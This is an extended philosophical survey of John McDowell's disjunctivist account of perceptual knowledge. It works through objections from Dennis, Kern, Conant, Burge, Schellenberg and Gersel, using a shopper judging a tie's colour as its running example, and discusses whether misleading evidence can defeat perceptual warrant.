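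Dennis argues that this response is incompatible with McDowell's conclusion. The zoo example suggests one way this could be so. The visitor would have the same general knowledge about zoos if she were looking at a painted mule, so the support it gives her is defeasible. If the shopper's support is like that, it does not give her the indefeasible warrant McDowell wants. If her support is instead that she sees the colour, it is indefeasible, but the zoo example no longer explains how she can have it without being able to tell the cases apart.

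Dennis considers the difficulty central to McDowell's strategy. McDowell accepts the sceptic's premise that people cannot distinguish genuine experiences from misleading ones, and rejects only the inference that their warrant is therefore defeasible. But if the premise is incompatible with indefeasible warrant, the inference is sound. Dennis concludes that McDowell must either reject the premise or give up indefeasible warrant. He adds that the response available in McDowell's own work depends on a mistaken conception of fallibility.

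The golf analogy lends some support to that last complaint. A golfer who misses a putt in clear weather can see that she has missed, so her capacity is fallible only in the sense that she sometimes fails. McDowell says that perceptual capacities are also fallible in a second sense, because people cannot always recognise their failures. The putting example does not show that a capacity fallible in this second sense can still give its possessor knowledge of her successes. But McDowell argues for that separately, on the grounds that the shopper's ignorance in the bad case does not imply ignorance in the good case.

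That argument also suggests how McDowell can answer Dennis. "She cannot tell the cases apart" may mean that in the bad case she cannot tell that she is not in the good one. This is true, and it is all that being misled gives anyone reason to believe. The sentence may instead mean that she cannot tell in either case which one she is in. If the sceptic means that, McDowell should reject the premise. Rödl already does so in the passage McDowell quotes, where he says that when he perceives how things are, he can distinguish his situation from any in which he would be fooled. So McDowell can take the first of Dennis's options and still accept that the shopper would fail a sorting test. He has to give up the ordinary assumption that anyone who can tell that she is in one situation and not another could also sort the two. Some readers will think this is too much to give up, but the sober man would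 do no better than the shopper at sorting if he had to do half of it while drunk.

### Kern on failure and luck

Kern presents the difficulty as a paradox. Perceptual knowledge must rest on experiences that guarantee the truth of what a person judges, because nobody can know what is false. But it also seems that such knowledge must rest on experiences that are compatible with error, because people are fallible. Like McDowell, Kern keeps the first claim and rejects the second, but she demands more of capacities than he does.

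Hazlett (2017), in a review of *Sources of Knowledge*, explains this demand through Kern's criticism of Ernest Sosa, who thinks that knowledge comes from competences that usually produce true beliefs. On Sosa's account, a person can use such a competence in suitable conditions and still get things wrong. Kern objects that whether she succeeds would then be a matter of luck, so her success could not be knowledge. Kern thinks a capacity for knowledge must guarantee truth when the circumstances are right. Hazlett replies that an expert shooter may hit the target nine times out of ten even in ideal conditions, and he doubts that the nine hits are only luck. He grants that they are lucky in the sense that skill and good conditions did not guarantee them, but he sees no clear reason why knowledge must be free of that kind of luck.

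Hazlett is right about the shooter, and McDowell's analogy requires him to agree, since good golfers sometimes miss on still days and smooth greens. If Kern's standard applied to golf, the 80 successful putts would all be luck. Her demand is attractive in the case of perception because, if every failure is due to something unfavourable, such as the lamps, failures have no bearing on what happens in good light. But people sometimes look carefully in good light and still make mistakes. Kern could say that something must have been unfavourable then too, but unless she can say what it was, the guarantee becomes trivial. McDowell does better to claim only that successful exercises of the capacity give indefeasible warrants, whatever explains the failures.

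Some mistakes may not be the fault of experience. Longworth imagines a drinker whose experience guarantees that the glass in front of him contains a Haut-Médoc, but who, for lack of training, judges that the wine is Chilean. If this can happen, his fallibility does not count against the warrant that his experience offered him. The example assumes that perceiving and judging are separate, so that one can go well while the other goes badly. Kern rejects that assumption. She thinks there is only one capacity, for knowledge, and that an experience without knowledge is an exercise of it that falls short. *Kern, the Two-Capacity View, and Paradigmatic Exercises of Rationality* describes her target as the view that our capacity for perceptual knowledge consists of two others, one for perceiving and one for judging, and argues that defenders of this view can resist her. Tegtmeyer (2024), in *Distinguishing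 Failed from Incomplete Knowledge*, defends Kern's view against a kind of case she had not considered, and his title suggests that an exercise may fall short in more than one way.

### Conant: seeing without knowing it

McDowell disagrees with his closest allies about the case of a cautious shopper. She believes that the shop's lamps make blue ties look green, but the owner has replaced them without telling her. She looks at a green tie and declines to say what colour it is. When she learns about the new lamps, she says that she had been seeing that it was green all along. McDowell used this example against Barry Stroud, who thought that nobody can see that something is so without accepting that it is. For McDowell, seeing that something is so puts a person in a position to know it, but she may not accept it and so may not know it.

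Conant, in *Resolute Disjunctivism*, accepts most of McDowell's picture. He agrees that we understand the bad case through the good one. Merely seeming to see is to seeing as stage thunder is to thunder, and it would be a mistake to think of real thunder as stage thunder with something added. But he thinks McDowell makes the same kind of mistake. McDowell supposes that the cautious shopper and a confident one both see that the tie is green, and that the confident one knows it because she also accepts what she sees. Conant regards this shared seeing as a new highest common factor. He thinks that when perception is working as well as it can, the shopper's seeing that the tie is green is her knowing it, with no separate step of acceptance.

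Conant calls the cautious shopper's seeing "self-alienated" and compares it to sleepwalking. A sleepwalker can say afterwards that he was sleepwalking, and an onlooker can say so at the time, but the sleepwalker cannot knowingly report it while he is doing it. Similarly, the cautious shopper can't say while she is looking, "I see that it is green, but I don't know that I see it." Conant infers that we understand her kind of seeing only as a defective form of the ordinary kind, in which the person can say "I see".

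Conant also describes a lecturer who has drawn the Müller-Lyer lines on a blackboard. While he is out of the room, his students lengthen the line that already looked longer. He returns, points to it and announces that it merely appears longer. Their laughter makes him realise what they have done. The line looked longer to him and was longer, but he knows that it is longer because he worked it out, not simply because he saw it. Conant denies that this is a good case, though many philosophers would count it as one because the lecturer was never subject to an illusion. Conant concludes that perception can fall short of its best in many ways, of which being fooled is only the most extreme.

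Conant's criticism exposes a tension. On McDowell's account, the cautious shopper is in a position that guarantees that the tie is green, but she has no idea that she is in it, like the golfer in the fog whose ball is already in the hole. McDowell claims that whoever *knows* something by perceiving can know that this is how she knows it, but this does not help, because the cautious shopper does not yet know the tie's colour. So McDowell must say either that she has no warrant while she doubts, or that a warrant can be available to someone who would be unreasonable to use it. Conant avoids the choice by counting a case as the best case only if the person knows what she sees.

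Following him would create a problem for McDowell, who needs experience to be distinct from judgement, both to answer Davidson and because he wants what a person sees to be her ground for what she judges. If the shopper's seeing is already a judgement, it is less clear what she bases that judgement on. Conant, following Stroud, thinks that a content cannot be a person's reason for anything until she has accepted it. That may be true of a mere content, but since 2008 McDowell has said that the shopper has the tie itself and its colour in view, and that this is not yet a claim for her to accept or reject.

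Conant's comparison with sleepwalking also doesn't establish that the two shoppers see in different senses. The cautious shopper cannot say "I see that it is green" while she doubts it, but this may be because of her doubt and not because her seeing is of another kind. When she hears about the new lamps, she can rely on what she saw before without looking again, which would be odd if she had not already had the colour properly in view. It seems more natural to say, with McDowell, that both shoppers saw the colour of the tie but only the confident one was in a position to make use of it. If so, what they shared was not a mere appearance, since neither could have had it without a green tie in front of her.

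## How the relational and the conceptual claims work together

When McDowell says that both shoppers saw the tie's colour, he is making two claims. In a formula that Black quotes, he defines perception as a capacity to get into states in which some feature of the environment is "perceptually present to one's self-consciously rational awareness". The first half of the formula makes the relational claim that the colour itself is present to the shopper, as it could not be if the tie were blue. The second half makes the conceptual claim that the shopper can think about the colour and about her own seeing of it, and that her concepts already shape how it is present to her. Some philosophers accept the relational claim but think the conceptual one undermines it.

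### What content seems to leave out

John Campbell and Bill Brewer hold a relational view, on which perceiving consists in a relation to things in the environment and could not occur without them. They deny that experience represents those things as being any particular way. Schellenberg (2017) sets out their arguments in *In Defense of Perceptual Content* to answer them. Campbell thinks that when someone looks around a room, "the actual layout of the room itself" makes her experience feel the way it does. He accepts that the brain processes a great deal of information before anyone sees anything, but he thinks this processing reveals the room to her rather than giving her a representation of it.

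Their complaint about content is clearest when two things look exactly alike. Suppose that while the shopper blinks, the owner swaps the green tie for another that looks the same. If her experience represents only that there is a green tie in front of her, it represents the same thing before and after the swap. Brewer argues that such content gives people only a description, which more than one thing could fit. But the shopper can say "that tie" and know which one she means. Campbell thinks only a simple relation between her and the tie could give her this knowledge. He also thinks that if experience merely represented things, it could not explain how people acquire concepts of the objects around them.

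Brewer also argues that the shopper's seeing the tie cannot consist in the truth of sentences about how it looks to her, because the many such sentences that are true are true because she sees it. Schellenberg can agree, since an experience might have a content that nobody has put into a sentence. Brewer's other argument is that a relation cannot be accurate or inaccurate. But something that stands in a relation can also have a content. A portrait, for example, is related to its sitter and can still be a good or bad likeness.

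The argument from duplicates is stronger, but it counts only against content that leaves out the particular object. A defender of content could include the relation to that object in the content, so that swapping the object for a duplicate would change the content. McDowell used to hold a view of this kind. He thought intuitional content, which he attributed to experience in 2008, depended on the object in view, so that nobody could have an experience with that content in the object's absence. In 2013 he withdrew this claim and answered the relational philosophers in another way.

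### In touch with things by having content

McDowell gives his new answer in *Perceptual Experience: Both Relational and Contentful* (2013). He begins with an argument that seems to force a choice between the relation and the content. *The middle sections of McDowell’s ‘Perceptual Experience’* (2014) reconstructs the argument in two stages.

The first stage starts from the requirement that a person be able to tell, in having an experience, what it contributes to her knowledge. If experiences have content, they must contribute by having the content they do. But people sometimes take an experience to make knowledge available when it does not. McDowell denies that haste or inattention explains all these mistakes, because a careful person can make them too. So it seems that if an experience contributes to knowledge by having content, it cannot do so by bringing the world into view.

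At the second stage, philosophers respond to this conditional in opposite ways. Some hold that experience has content but deny that it brings the world into view, and they accept only a defeasible warrant. Others, including Travis, hold that experience brings the world into view but deny that it has content. The shopper's experience itself then gives her no warrant, and her warrant depends entirely on how good she is at bringing what she sees under concepts.

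McDowell rejects the conditional, so he does not have to choose. The shopper uses the same capacity to see the tie and to learn what her experience contributes, so McDowell's earlier point about fallible capacities applies here too. He first used that point against philosophers who think perceptual warrant is always defeasible, and he now uses it against philosophers who agree with him that it can be indefeasible.

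McDowell now allows the shopper's experience to have the same content in the good case and the bad case, namely that there is something green and narrow in front of her. He calls such content *de se*, Latin for "about oneself", because it places things in relation to the perceiver. The words "in front of me" stand in for a much more exact position, but they do not pick out any particular tie. In the good case, having this content puts the shopper in touch with a tie, and she can then think that *that* tie is green. This thought is *de re*, or about a particular thing, and she could not have had it without the tie.

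So when the owner swaps the ties, the content of her experience stays the same, but she sees a different tie and can think a different thought about it. This accounts for the duplicates without making the content depend on either tie. McDowell accepts the relation that Campbell and Brewer wanted, but adds that experiences put people in such relations "by virtue of having content as they do".

*The middle sections of McDowell's 'Perceptual Experience'* concludes that content has become a highest common factor. That is correct, but it does not commit McDowell to the highest common factor view, because he no longer expects the content alone to supply the warrant. He says that a seeing and a mere appearance may have the same content but differ in *how* they have it. The obvious worry is that this phrase only names the difference between the cases.

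Sedivy (2019), in *New Issues in Epistemological Disjunctivism*, explains the phrase with three conditions for a tie to be present to someone. Her experience must have content that places a tie in relation to her. That content must belong to a wider set of capacities, which allow her to ask whether the circumstances are right for seeing what she seems to see. And the tie must be where the content places it and be as the content presents it. The shopper doesn't have to ask about the circumstances, but she must be able to. For Sedivy, this ability makes the tie's presence a reason that the shopper can consider as a reason, and not just something that prompts her to speak.

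McDowell denies that seeing can be divided into an appearance, which the shopper could have had anyway, and some facts about the shop, as a list of conditions might suggest. In his second reply to Burge, he compares appearances with mammals. A wolf is a mammal, and so is a whale, but nobody could make a wolf by starting with a mammal of no particular kind and adding something to it. The wolf is a mammal by being a wolf. Similarly, it appears to the shopper in daylight that the tie is green because she has its colour in view. The comparison shows that two things can have a feature in common without sharing a part, but not that appearances are like mammals in this respect. Campbell and Brewer are unlikely to raise this objection, since they also deny that seeing is an appearance with something added.

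### Where the two accounts disagree

McDowell imagines an experiment in which the lighting often makes things look the wrong colour, and the subject cannot tell when. When the light is good, a green thing looks green to her in the normal way, but McDowell denies that she is then in a position to know its colour by looking. Sedivy takes him to mean that the colour isn't present to her, whereas Campbell and Brewer would have to say that it is, because the light is good and nothing comes between her and the object. Sedivy thinks the case favours McDowell, because if the colour were fully in view, it would be hard to explain why the subject doesn't know what it is, and relational philosophers would have to treat her understanding of the situation as an afterthought.

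Their simple reply is that seeing a colour is different from being able to rely on having seen it. Their verdict also has some appeal, because Sedivy's reading makes the presence of a colour depend on something strange. On that reading, two people might look at the same green tie in the same good light with equally good eyes, yet its colour would be present to only one of them because of what the lighting had been like on other occasions.

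It isn't clear that McDowell goes so far. In a second version of the experiment, the experimenter tells the subject about the lighting, and McDowell says only that she is "not entitled to take its colours to be visually present to her", which leaves open whether they are present. This weaker claim also fits better with what he said about the cautious shopper, who had been seeing the tie's colour all along but was in no position to say so. If that is his view, he and the relational philosophers disagree less about when things are in view than about what makes their being in view a reason.

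### The argument as a whole

McDowell (2018), in *Perceptual Experience and Empirical Rationality*, connects being in view more closely with knowledge. He says that perceptual knowledge consists of judgements grounded in experiences in which people perceive how things are. He adds that saying a judgement rests on such an experience is just another way of saying that it is a successful exercise of perception, understood as a capacity for knowledge. The shopper therefore does not first succeed at seeing and then separately succeed at knowing. This brings McDowell closer to Conant, although he still distinguishes the experience from the judgement that rests on it.

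McDowell also holds that such a ground is necessary and sufficient for perceptual knowledge. Nobody can perceive that a tie is green unless it is green, so the ground entails that the judgement is true. The necessary condition fits the shopper better than the birdwatcher, because McDowell has to say that the birdwatcher perceives *that* the bird is a cardinal even though its being a cardinal is not part of what her experience presents.

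We can now put the argument that McDowell developed between 1982 and 2018 into five steps:

1. A rational person knows something only if she can recognise what warrants her in believing it.
2. A warrant that she could have had even if the belief were false is not enough for knowledge.
3. When perception goes well, a feature of the world is itself present to her, as it could not be if the belief were false.
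4. The presence of this feature can be her reason for the belief only if conceptual capacities are already at work in her experience of it.
5. In a rational person's experience they are at work, so perception can give her a warrant that is indefeasible and that she can recognise.

The first two steps are about what knowledge requires. If they are true, and people know such things as the colours of ties, then there must be warrants of the sort the conclusion describes, but these steps do not explain how there could be any. The third step explains why the warrant is so strong. Without that step, the shopper's experience might have the content of a claim and still give her only the warrant she would have had in front of a blue tie. The fourth step explains how the warrant comes to be her own. McDowell thinks that otherwise the tie might be in plain view and she would still have no reason to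 believe anything about it.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the first two steps, because it concerns only what perception *can* give. A philosopher who sets a lower standard for knowledge could accept the last three steps and regard indefeasible warrant as more than a knower needs.

Many philosophers accept one half of the view without the other. Gersel lists Brewer, Campbell and Travis among those who accept something like the third step but not the fourth, and he agrees with them. One could also accept that experience is conceptual but reject the third step. For example, someone who thought Sellars's account of "looks" was the whole truth about experience could say that experience always has the content of a claim, and that how good a reason it provides depends only on that content. Burge's account of entitlement, on which the shopper's warrant is of the same defeasible sort as a dog's,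 conflicts with each of the first four steps.

### Does knowledge need a guarantee?

Fallibilists reject the second step. Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman usually reject the first step too, because they think it is enough that the shopper forms her belief in a way that generally leads to true beliefs.

McDowell says that philosophers who have persuaded themselves that an inconclusive warrant can be enough for knowledge should find it embarrassing to explain how. He adds that the difficulty doesn't depend on Sellars's picture of the space of reasons. It arises whenever a knower has access to her warrant, because an inconclusive warrant would then leave open, from her own point of view, whether she was right. This argument has some force against a fallibilist who accepts the first step, but none against a reliabilist who rejects it. Most reliabilists are content with their view, but as Gersel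 observes, McDowell often writes as if people accepted reliabilism only as a last resort and would give it up once shown an alternative.

Gersel therefore thinks anyone who reads McDowell as arguing from the nature of knowledge will find the argument badly incomplete. On Gersel's reading, McDowell's real reason for thinking experience must sometimes guarantee truth comes from realism, the view that people think about a world that does not depend on their minds. This reason emerges from McDowell's early debate with the Oxford philosopher of language Michael Dummett.

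Dummett held that a difference in what people mean must show in how they rationally use their words. Someone who grasps the concept of a square, for example, will sometimes treat square things differently from other things. Dummett inferred that people can think only about conditions they could in principle verify, which is a form of anti-realism. McDowell accepts the requirement but rejects the inference. He thinks Dummett went wrong by demanding that an outsider who did not share people's concepts be able to detect the difference.

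Many realists drop the requirement instead. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes exactly like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there and here would have used the word "water" in the same ways. Putnam thought they would still have been talking about different liquids, because they had different liquids around them. Dummett would say that the word covered both. McDowell agrees with Putnam that the liquids they thought about were different, but he can't explain the difference by causes alone. For him, the two groups must also have had different reasons for what they thought, since each had a different liquid in view.

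Gersel applies the same requirement to perception in general:

1. A difference in what people think about must make a difference somewhere to their reasons for thinking it.
2. We can imagine someone whose thoughts are never about ties, but only about the evidence that there are ties.
3. If experience never gave the shopper a reason that guaranteed the truth of a belief, her reasons would always consist of such evidence, and this other person could have exactly the same ones.
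4. Then nothing would make the shopper's thoughts about ties and not about the evidence.
5. So if people do think about the world, experience must sometimes give them reasons that guarantee truth.

The third step is open to an objection. When the friend mentions the lamps, the shopper gives up her belief that the tie is green. Someone who thought only about how things look would have nothing to give up, because the tie still looks green. So the two would reason differently even if neither ever had a conclusive reason. Gersel could reply by giving this other person more sophisticated thoughts, about whether all the evidence, including anything people might find out about the lamps, favours green. She would then change her mind whenever the shopper did. But the more closely her reasoning matches the shopper's, the harder it is to believe that she is not simply thinking about green ties.

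Another difficulty is that the shopper says and does the same things at the time in the good case and the bad case. McDowell still has to count the difference between her reasons as a difference in her rational practice. A philosopher like Putnam may ask why a difference in causes should not count too. McDowell would answer that causes are not reasons, which is true, but the answer assumes that only reasons can determine what a thought is about. Gersel acknowledges that the argument depends on this assumption, and that a reader could avoid the conclusion by giving up realism.

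Even so, if Gersel is right, a philosopher who denies that knowledge needs a guarantee may have to admit that perception provides one. Whether knowledge needs one then becomes a less urgent question. Someone who sees a neighbour's car in the driveway may count as knowing that the neighbour is at home, but her ground for thinking that the car is there is plainly better. Gersel thinks McDowell cares very little where we set the standard for knowledge between these two cases. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper, where McDowell argues that perceptual knowledge requires a ground that entails truth, unless he would classify the belief about the neighbour as another kind of knowledge.

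### The same light on the eye

Burge's most ambitious objection is to the third step. He argues that the science of vision rules out any view on which the shopper is in a fundamentally different perceptual state in the good case than in the bad one. In *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?*, Goldhaber (2019) reconstructs the argument and defends McDowell against it.

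Light reaching the eyes usually fits many scenes. A chair fifteen metres away can produce the same stimulation as a larger chair at twenty metres if there are no landmarks to compare them with. Brightness is just as ambiguous. The black print of a book may reflect ten times as much light outdoors as the white page did indoors, yet the print still looks black and the page white. Psychologists explain this with principles that lead the visual system to favour one interpretation of the light. These principles usually produce accurate results in ordinary surroundings and can produce illusions elsewhere.

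Burge infers what he calls the proximality principle. If a person's psychological condition is the same and nothing interferes, the same stimulation of the senses will produce the same type of perceptual state. Suppose, then, that the blue tie under the lamps sends exactly the same pattern of light to the shopper's eyes as the green tie does in daylight. The argument runs:

1. The same stimulation can lead to a correct perception or to an illusion, depending on the surroundings.
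2. The same stimulation produces the same type of perceptual state.
3. So the shopper can be in the same type of perceptual state in the good case and the bad case.
4. But disjunctivists deny that the two cases share any such type.

McDowell replies that he has never denied it, since his disjunctive conception distinguishes the two cases only by what they entitle the shopper to believe. Burge later explained that he was criticising the denial of any *fundamental* type that helps to explain perception. Goldhaber answers that what counts as fundamental depends on what one is trying to explain. The two cases are alike for the purposes of a vision scientist, who wants to know how patterns of light lead to appearances, but not for those of McDowell, who wants to know how the shopper can be in a position to know the colour of the tie.

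Goldhaber's best evidence for this answer is Burge's own remark that "notions of warrant do not appear in psychology". If so, psychologists can't have discovered that the shopper's warrant is the same in both cases. Burge might reply that psychologists try to explain how vision gets things approximately right. Goldhaber thinks this misdescribes their work. When people look into an Ames room, a distorted room that seems rectangular from one spot, researchers often say that the visual system is working properly even though it produces an illusion. Goldhaber also points out that followers of the psychologist James Gibson study perception without attributing representations to it, so scientists have not agreed on a single way of classifying perceptual states.

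Goldhaber probably understates the role of accuracy in vision science, since a theory of depth perception would be of little interest if people rarely saw depth correctly. But McDowell doesn't need him to be right about this. A theory may explain why the shopper usually gets colours right without implying anything about how good her reason is on a particular occasion.

The argument from vision science therefore limits the third step but doesn't refute it. McDowell can't say that the presence of the tie's colour affects the shopper's visual system beyond the effect of the light. Anyone who thinks that a person's mental life depends only on what goes on inside her will find this decisive. According to *Disjunctivism and Cartesian Idealization* (2022), the central disagreement is that Burge treats the mind as a self-contained system and McDowell does not. If seeing the tie is a state that includes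 the tie, then fixing everything up to the surface of the eye does not settle whether the shopper is in that state.

Goldhaber traces Burge's opposition to disjunctivism back to Burge's own theory of knowledge. Burge holds that perception can contribute to a person's reasons only what the good and bad cases share, and that the rest of what knowledge requires lies outside her, for instance in the fit between her visual system and her normal surroundings. Subotić (2023) summarises the diagnosis in *Misfiring*, writing that Burge's assumptions about human rationality virtually force him to find a conflict between disjunctivism and psychology. Goldhaber doesn't think either side has won the argument about knowledge, and the science gives no reason to prefer Burge's side.

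### Relation and content without concepts

Schellenberg agrees with McDowell that perceiving is both a relation to things and a way of representing them. But her account makes the fourth step look unnecessary, because the capacities it relies on are not capacities for judging.

Schellenberg argues that to see the tie, the shopper must at least tell it apart from its surroundings and single it out. The shopper does this with perceptual capacities, such as the capacity to distinguish green from other colours. She can use the same capacity on other green things, and she can use it without singling out anything green. Schellenberg concludes that using it puts the shopper in a state that can recur and can be accurate or inaccurate, and that such a state represents the world. The state also involves a relation to the world, because the capacity's function is to single out green things. It keeps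 this function even when it fails, so we can understand what happens in the bad case only by reference to the good one.

On this account the good and bad cases share a general type of content, which corresponds to what the experience is like, but differ in their particular, or "token", content. In daylight the token content includes the tie's actual green. Under the lamps there is no green for the shopper to single out, and the token content has a gap where the green would have been.

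Schellenberg uses token content to improve on Campbell's treatment of duplicates. Campbell discusses someone who sees a woman running, sees the same woman jumping, and infers that she is doing both. He thinks the person's experience must make it apparent that this is one woman. If there were really two women, identical twins, he would seem to have to say the experience would feel different, which is hard to believe if the onlooker noticed nothing. Schellenberg says the experience would feel the same but have a different token content. McDowell could say it would feel the same and have the same content, but the onlooker would be seeing two women. Both answers are more plausible than the one Campbell seems committed to.

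Schellenberg's account also deals with animals and infants more easily than McDowell's does. If being able to tell things apart is enough to put them in view, we can more easily understand how experience could help people acquire their first concepts, as Campbell thought it must.

But Schellenberg claims only that her account explains knowledge of particular things about as well as Campbell's does. She does not try to show that experience gives the shopper an indefeasible warrant. Gersel classifies her earlier work with Burge's, on the ground that she gives experiences the same rational force in the good and bad cases even though their contents differ. To get McDowell's conclusion from her account, one would have to add that the tie's actual green, which is part of the content only in daylight, gives the shopper a better reason then, and that the shopper can recognise this reason.

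McDowell could argue that this is where concepts are needed. If the capacity by which the shopper sees the tie did not involve her understanding, she would need a separate capacity to tell whether she was seeing the tie or only seemed to be. He suggests that people imagine this second capacity would have to be infallible, and then despair of having it. On his view she doesn't need one, because if her understanding is already engaged in seeing the tie, she can know by that same act that she sees it. This is a better argument for the fourth step than the claim that only something conceptual can be a reason, since it explains what the concepts are for. It would still not persuade Schellenberg if the shopper could first single out the green tie and then, using concepts that had played no part in the seeing, judge correctly that she saw it. This second capacity could be as fallible as the first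 and still sometimes succeed, which is all McDowell requires of any capacity for knowledge.

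## Whether misleading evidence can defeat perceptual knowledge

Someone can see how things are and still have good reason to think that she doesn't. Suppose a shopper sees in daylight that a tie is green, and believes that it is. Her friend, who often knows about such things, then tells her that the shop has green lamps, which make white ties look green. The friend is mistaken. Most people would say that the shopper ought to stop believing that the tie is green, and most philosophers would add that if she keeps believing it, she no longer knows it. Yet McDowell calls her warrant indefeasible, and it isn't obvious how a false remark could take away such a warrant.

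Misleading evidence often destroys knowledge simply by destroying belief, as Moeller (2014) observes in *Defeasible Knowledge*. Philosophers go further than the ordinary verdict in claiming that such evidence can destroy knowledge even when the belief survives, or prevent knowledge if the evidence comes first. They distinguish two ways in which evidence can do this. The friend's remark is an undercutting defeater, since it gives the shopper a reason to drop her belief without suggesting that the tie is some other colour. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. In Moeller's example, a man reads in The Guardian that Manchester United won a match and then reads in The Times that they lost.

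### What "indefeasible" promises

To say that the shopper's warrant is indefeasible could mean any of these:

- The warrant is *conclusive*: she could not have it if the tie were not green.
- It is *immune*: while she has it, nothing she learns can undermine it.
- It is *permanent*: nothing she learns could make it rational for her to lose it.

McDowell needs only the claim that perceptual warrant is conclusive. Graham and Pedersen (2020), in *Dretske & McDowell on perceptual knowledge, conclusive reasons, and epistemological disjunctivism*, point out that whenever he explains the word "indefeasible", he takes it to mean "conclusive", and that he told Burge he could do without the word.

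The fact that a warrant is conclusive does not show that it is also immune. If the shopper sees that the tie is green, it follows that the tie is green, and this still follows whatever her friend says. But the friend has given her a reason to doubt that she sees that it is green. If the remark leaves her warrant in place but makes it unreasonable for her to use it, the warrant is conclusive without being immune. If the remark takes the warrant away, the warrant may be immune, but it is not permanent.

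### A hundred ties

Suppose that over the years the shopper looks at one tie in each of 100 shops, and they all look green to her. Ninety are green ties in ordinary light, and ten are white ties under green lamps. Her friend warns her about the lighting in all ten shops with green lamps and, by mistake, in ten of the others, so half of the 20 warnings are false.

How much a warning should affect her depends on what her evidence is:

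- If her evidence is that the tie looks green, the probability that it is green is 90/100, or 0.9, before she learns whether her friend has a warning to give. After a warning it is 10/20, or 0.5.
- If her evidence is that she sees that the tie is green, the probability is 90/90, or 1, because she has this evidence only in the 90 shops with ordinary light. After a warning it is 10/10, which is still 1.

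Anyone who takes the perceiver's evidence to be how the tie looks can therefore explain defeat simply. Gupta can too, since on his account the warning changes the view she brings to her experience. On McDowell's account, her evidence gives the same support after the warning as before. The warning can matter only by removing that evidence, so that she no longer sees that the tie is green, or by removing her right to rely on it.

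In either case McDowell can agree that she should then be about 50 per cent confident. He holds that appearances as such provide reasons that are "good as far as they go", a remark Graham and Pedersen quote against readers who think he gives misleading appearances no rational force. So a shopper who cannot rely on having seen the tie's colour still has a reason, based on how the tie looks, for a belief about its colour.

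### Seeing that it is green without knowing it

Many philosophers would say that the warning removes the evidence. In *The Formulation of Epistemological Disjunctivism*, French (2016) describes as standard the view that seeing that something is so is a way of knowing it. Dretske and Timothy Williamson hold this view. If they are right, and the shopper no longer knows that the tie is green, then she no longer sees that it is green, although she still sees the tie.

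This does not suit McDowell, who wants the shopper's knowledge to be based on her seeing. If seeing that the tie is green is already knowing it, the seeing can hardly be the basis of that knowledge. Pritchard calls this the basis problem. McDowell avoids it by denying, in his 2002 reply to Stroud, that seeing that something is so entails knowing it. But the cautious shopper in his example never believed that the tie was green, which is enough to explain why she did not know it. The example leaves open what to say about someone who hears a warning and goes on believing.

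Pritchard discusses a case that comes closer to answering this. Someone looks at a barn in good conditions, and an otherwise reliable informant tells her, falsely, that she is in a district full of barn façades. Pritchard says that she ought not to believe there is a barn in front of her, and so cannot know it. But if she later learned that the informant was wrong, she could naturally say that she had seen that there was a barn. He concludes that seeing that something is so guarantees that a person is in a good position to know it, although she may be unable to make proper use of that position.

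Pritchard and McDowell agree that a person can still see that something is so despite misleading evidence. But Pritchard says that she lacks knowledge because she *ought* not to believe it, and McDowell needs to say this too if he is to deny knowledge to someone who believes it anyway. Her position can be good even when it would be wrong to rely on it. Similarly, if a guard mistakenly tells a traveller that her valid train ticket has expired, she still has everything she needs for the journey, but she also has a good reason not to board.

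French doubts Pritchard's solution to the basis problem and suggests instead that seeing a *thing*, such as a lemon or a barn, supports the belief. This leaves open whether seeing *that* something is so is already knowledge. It also fits McDowell's 2008 revision, on which the shopper has a green tie in view without yet having made any claim about it. But the suggestion does not explain defeat. The warning does not stop her from having the green tie in view, and she could not have a green tie in view if the tie were white. Her ground is therefore as conclusive as before, and we still need to know why she may not rely on it.

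### Dismissing the friend

If the shopper may rely on it, she can give her friend a short answer:

1. I see that this tie is green.
2. I could not see that by looking if the light here were deceptive.
3. So the light here is not deceptive, and you are mistaken.

Both premises are true and the conclusion follows, but someone who responded to every warning this way would be absurdly dogmatic. Saul Kripke noticed that the problem is general. Anyone who knows something can infer that any evidence against it is misleading, and it seems sensible to disregard evidence one knows to be misleading. It would follow that once people know something, they can ignore any later evidence against it. Gilbert Harman replied that acquiring the new evidence may itself destroy the knowledge, so the person can no longer draw the inference.

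McDowell has a particular reason to worry about the short answer, because he lets people argue in a similar way that there is no Cartesian demon. But the sceptic describes a possibility in which the shopper would be wrong without offering any evidence that it is actual. The friend does offer evidence, and half of the friend's warnings are correct. This puts the shopper in much the same position as the man in Wright's drug trial, so McDowell can dismiss the demon without dismissing the friend's warning.

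McDowell's answer to Wright was that seeing the tie's colour entitles the shopper to believe that she sees it. He must now add that she needs to have no good reason to doubt this. Wright might take the addition as a concession that seeing was never enough. McDowell could treat the absence of such reasons as he treats good light, as a condition that lets her use her warrant but isn't part of it. That seems reasonable, since people don't ordinarily base their beliefs about colour on the fact that nobody has warned them. The cases differ, though, because bad light stops her from seeing the colour, whereas a false warning only makes it unreasonable for her to trust what she sees.

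### Reasons that are conclusive in the circumstances

Graham and Pedersen offer a way to understand how a reason can remain conclusive when the person has grounds to doubt it. They argue that McDowell's view of perceptual knowledge is close to one Dretske had defended since the late 1960s. Dretske thought that people know something only if they believe it for a conclusive reason, one they would not have unless the belief were true. It is enough that the laws of nature and the particular circumstances together rule out error, even if logic or the laws alone do not. If a car's fuel gauge is working properly, its reading gives the driver a conclusive reason to think there is petrol in the tank, even though other gauges stick.

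On this reading, McDowell's "favours from the world" are simply circumstances of this sort. He says that nobody could have as her reason that she sees a thing to be red if conditions were unsuitable for telling its colour, and that someone facing a real tomato in a place full of tomato façades lacks a conclusive warrant, even though her experience is accurate. Dretske gives the example of a man who sees his own cigarette lighter on a table but cannot know by looking that it is his, because another guest owns the same model engraved with the same initials.

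Green lamps and tomato façades are part of the circumstances, and can stop a reason from being conclusive. A false report of green lamps does not change the light, so the shopper's reason is as conclusive as before, but the report gives her grounds for thinking that it is not conclusive. This is also why the 100 ties had to hang in different shops. If one shop had mixed white ties under green lamps with green ties in ordinary light, and the shopper could not tell where the lamps were, McDowell would probably deny that she could know the colour of any tie there by looking, even if nobody had warned her.

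On Dretske's analysis, a person knows something if she believes it for a conclusive reason. A shopper who ignores her friend and goes on believing that the tie is green meets this condition, so she still knows that it is green. Graham and Pedersen say that on McDowell's view, a misleading defeater can block knowledge while the person still sees that something is so. They treat McDowell's remaining disagreement with Dretske as one about how to use the phrase "seeing that", but the two philosophers also seem to disagree about whether the shopper knows the colour of the tie.

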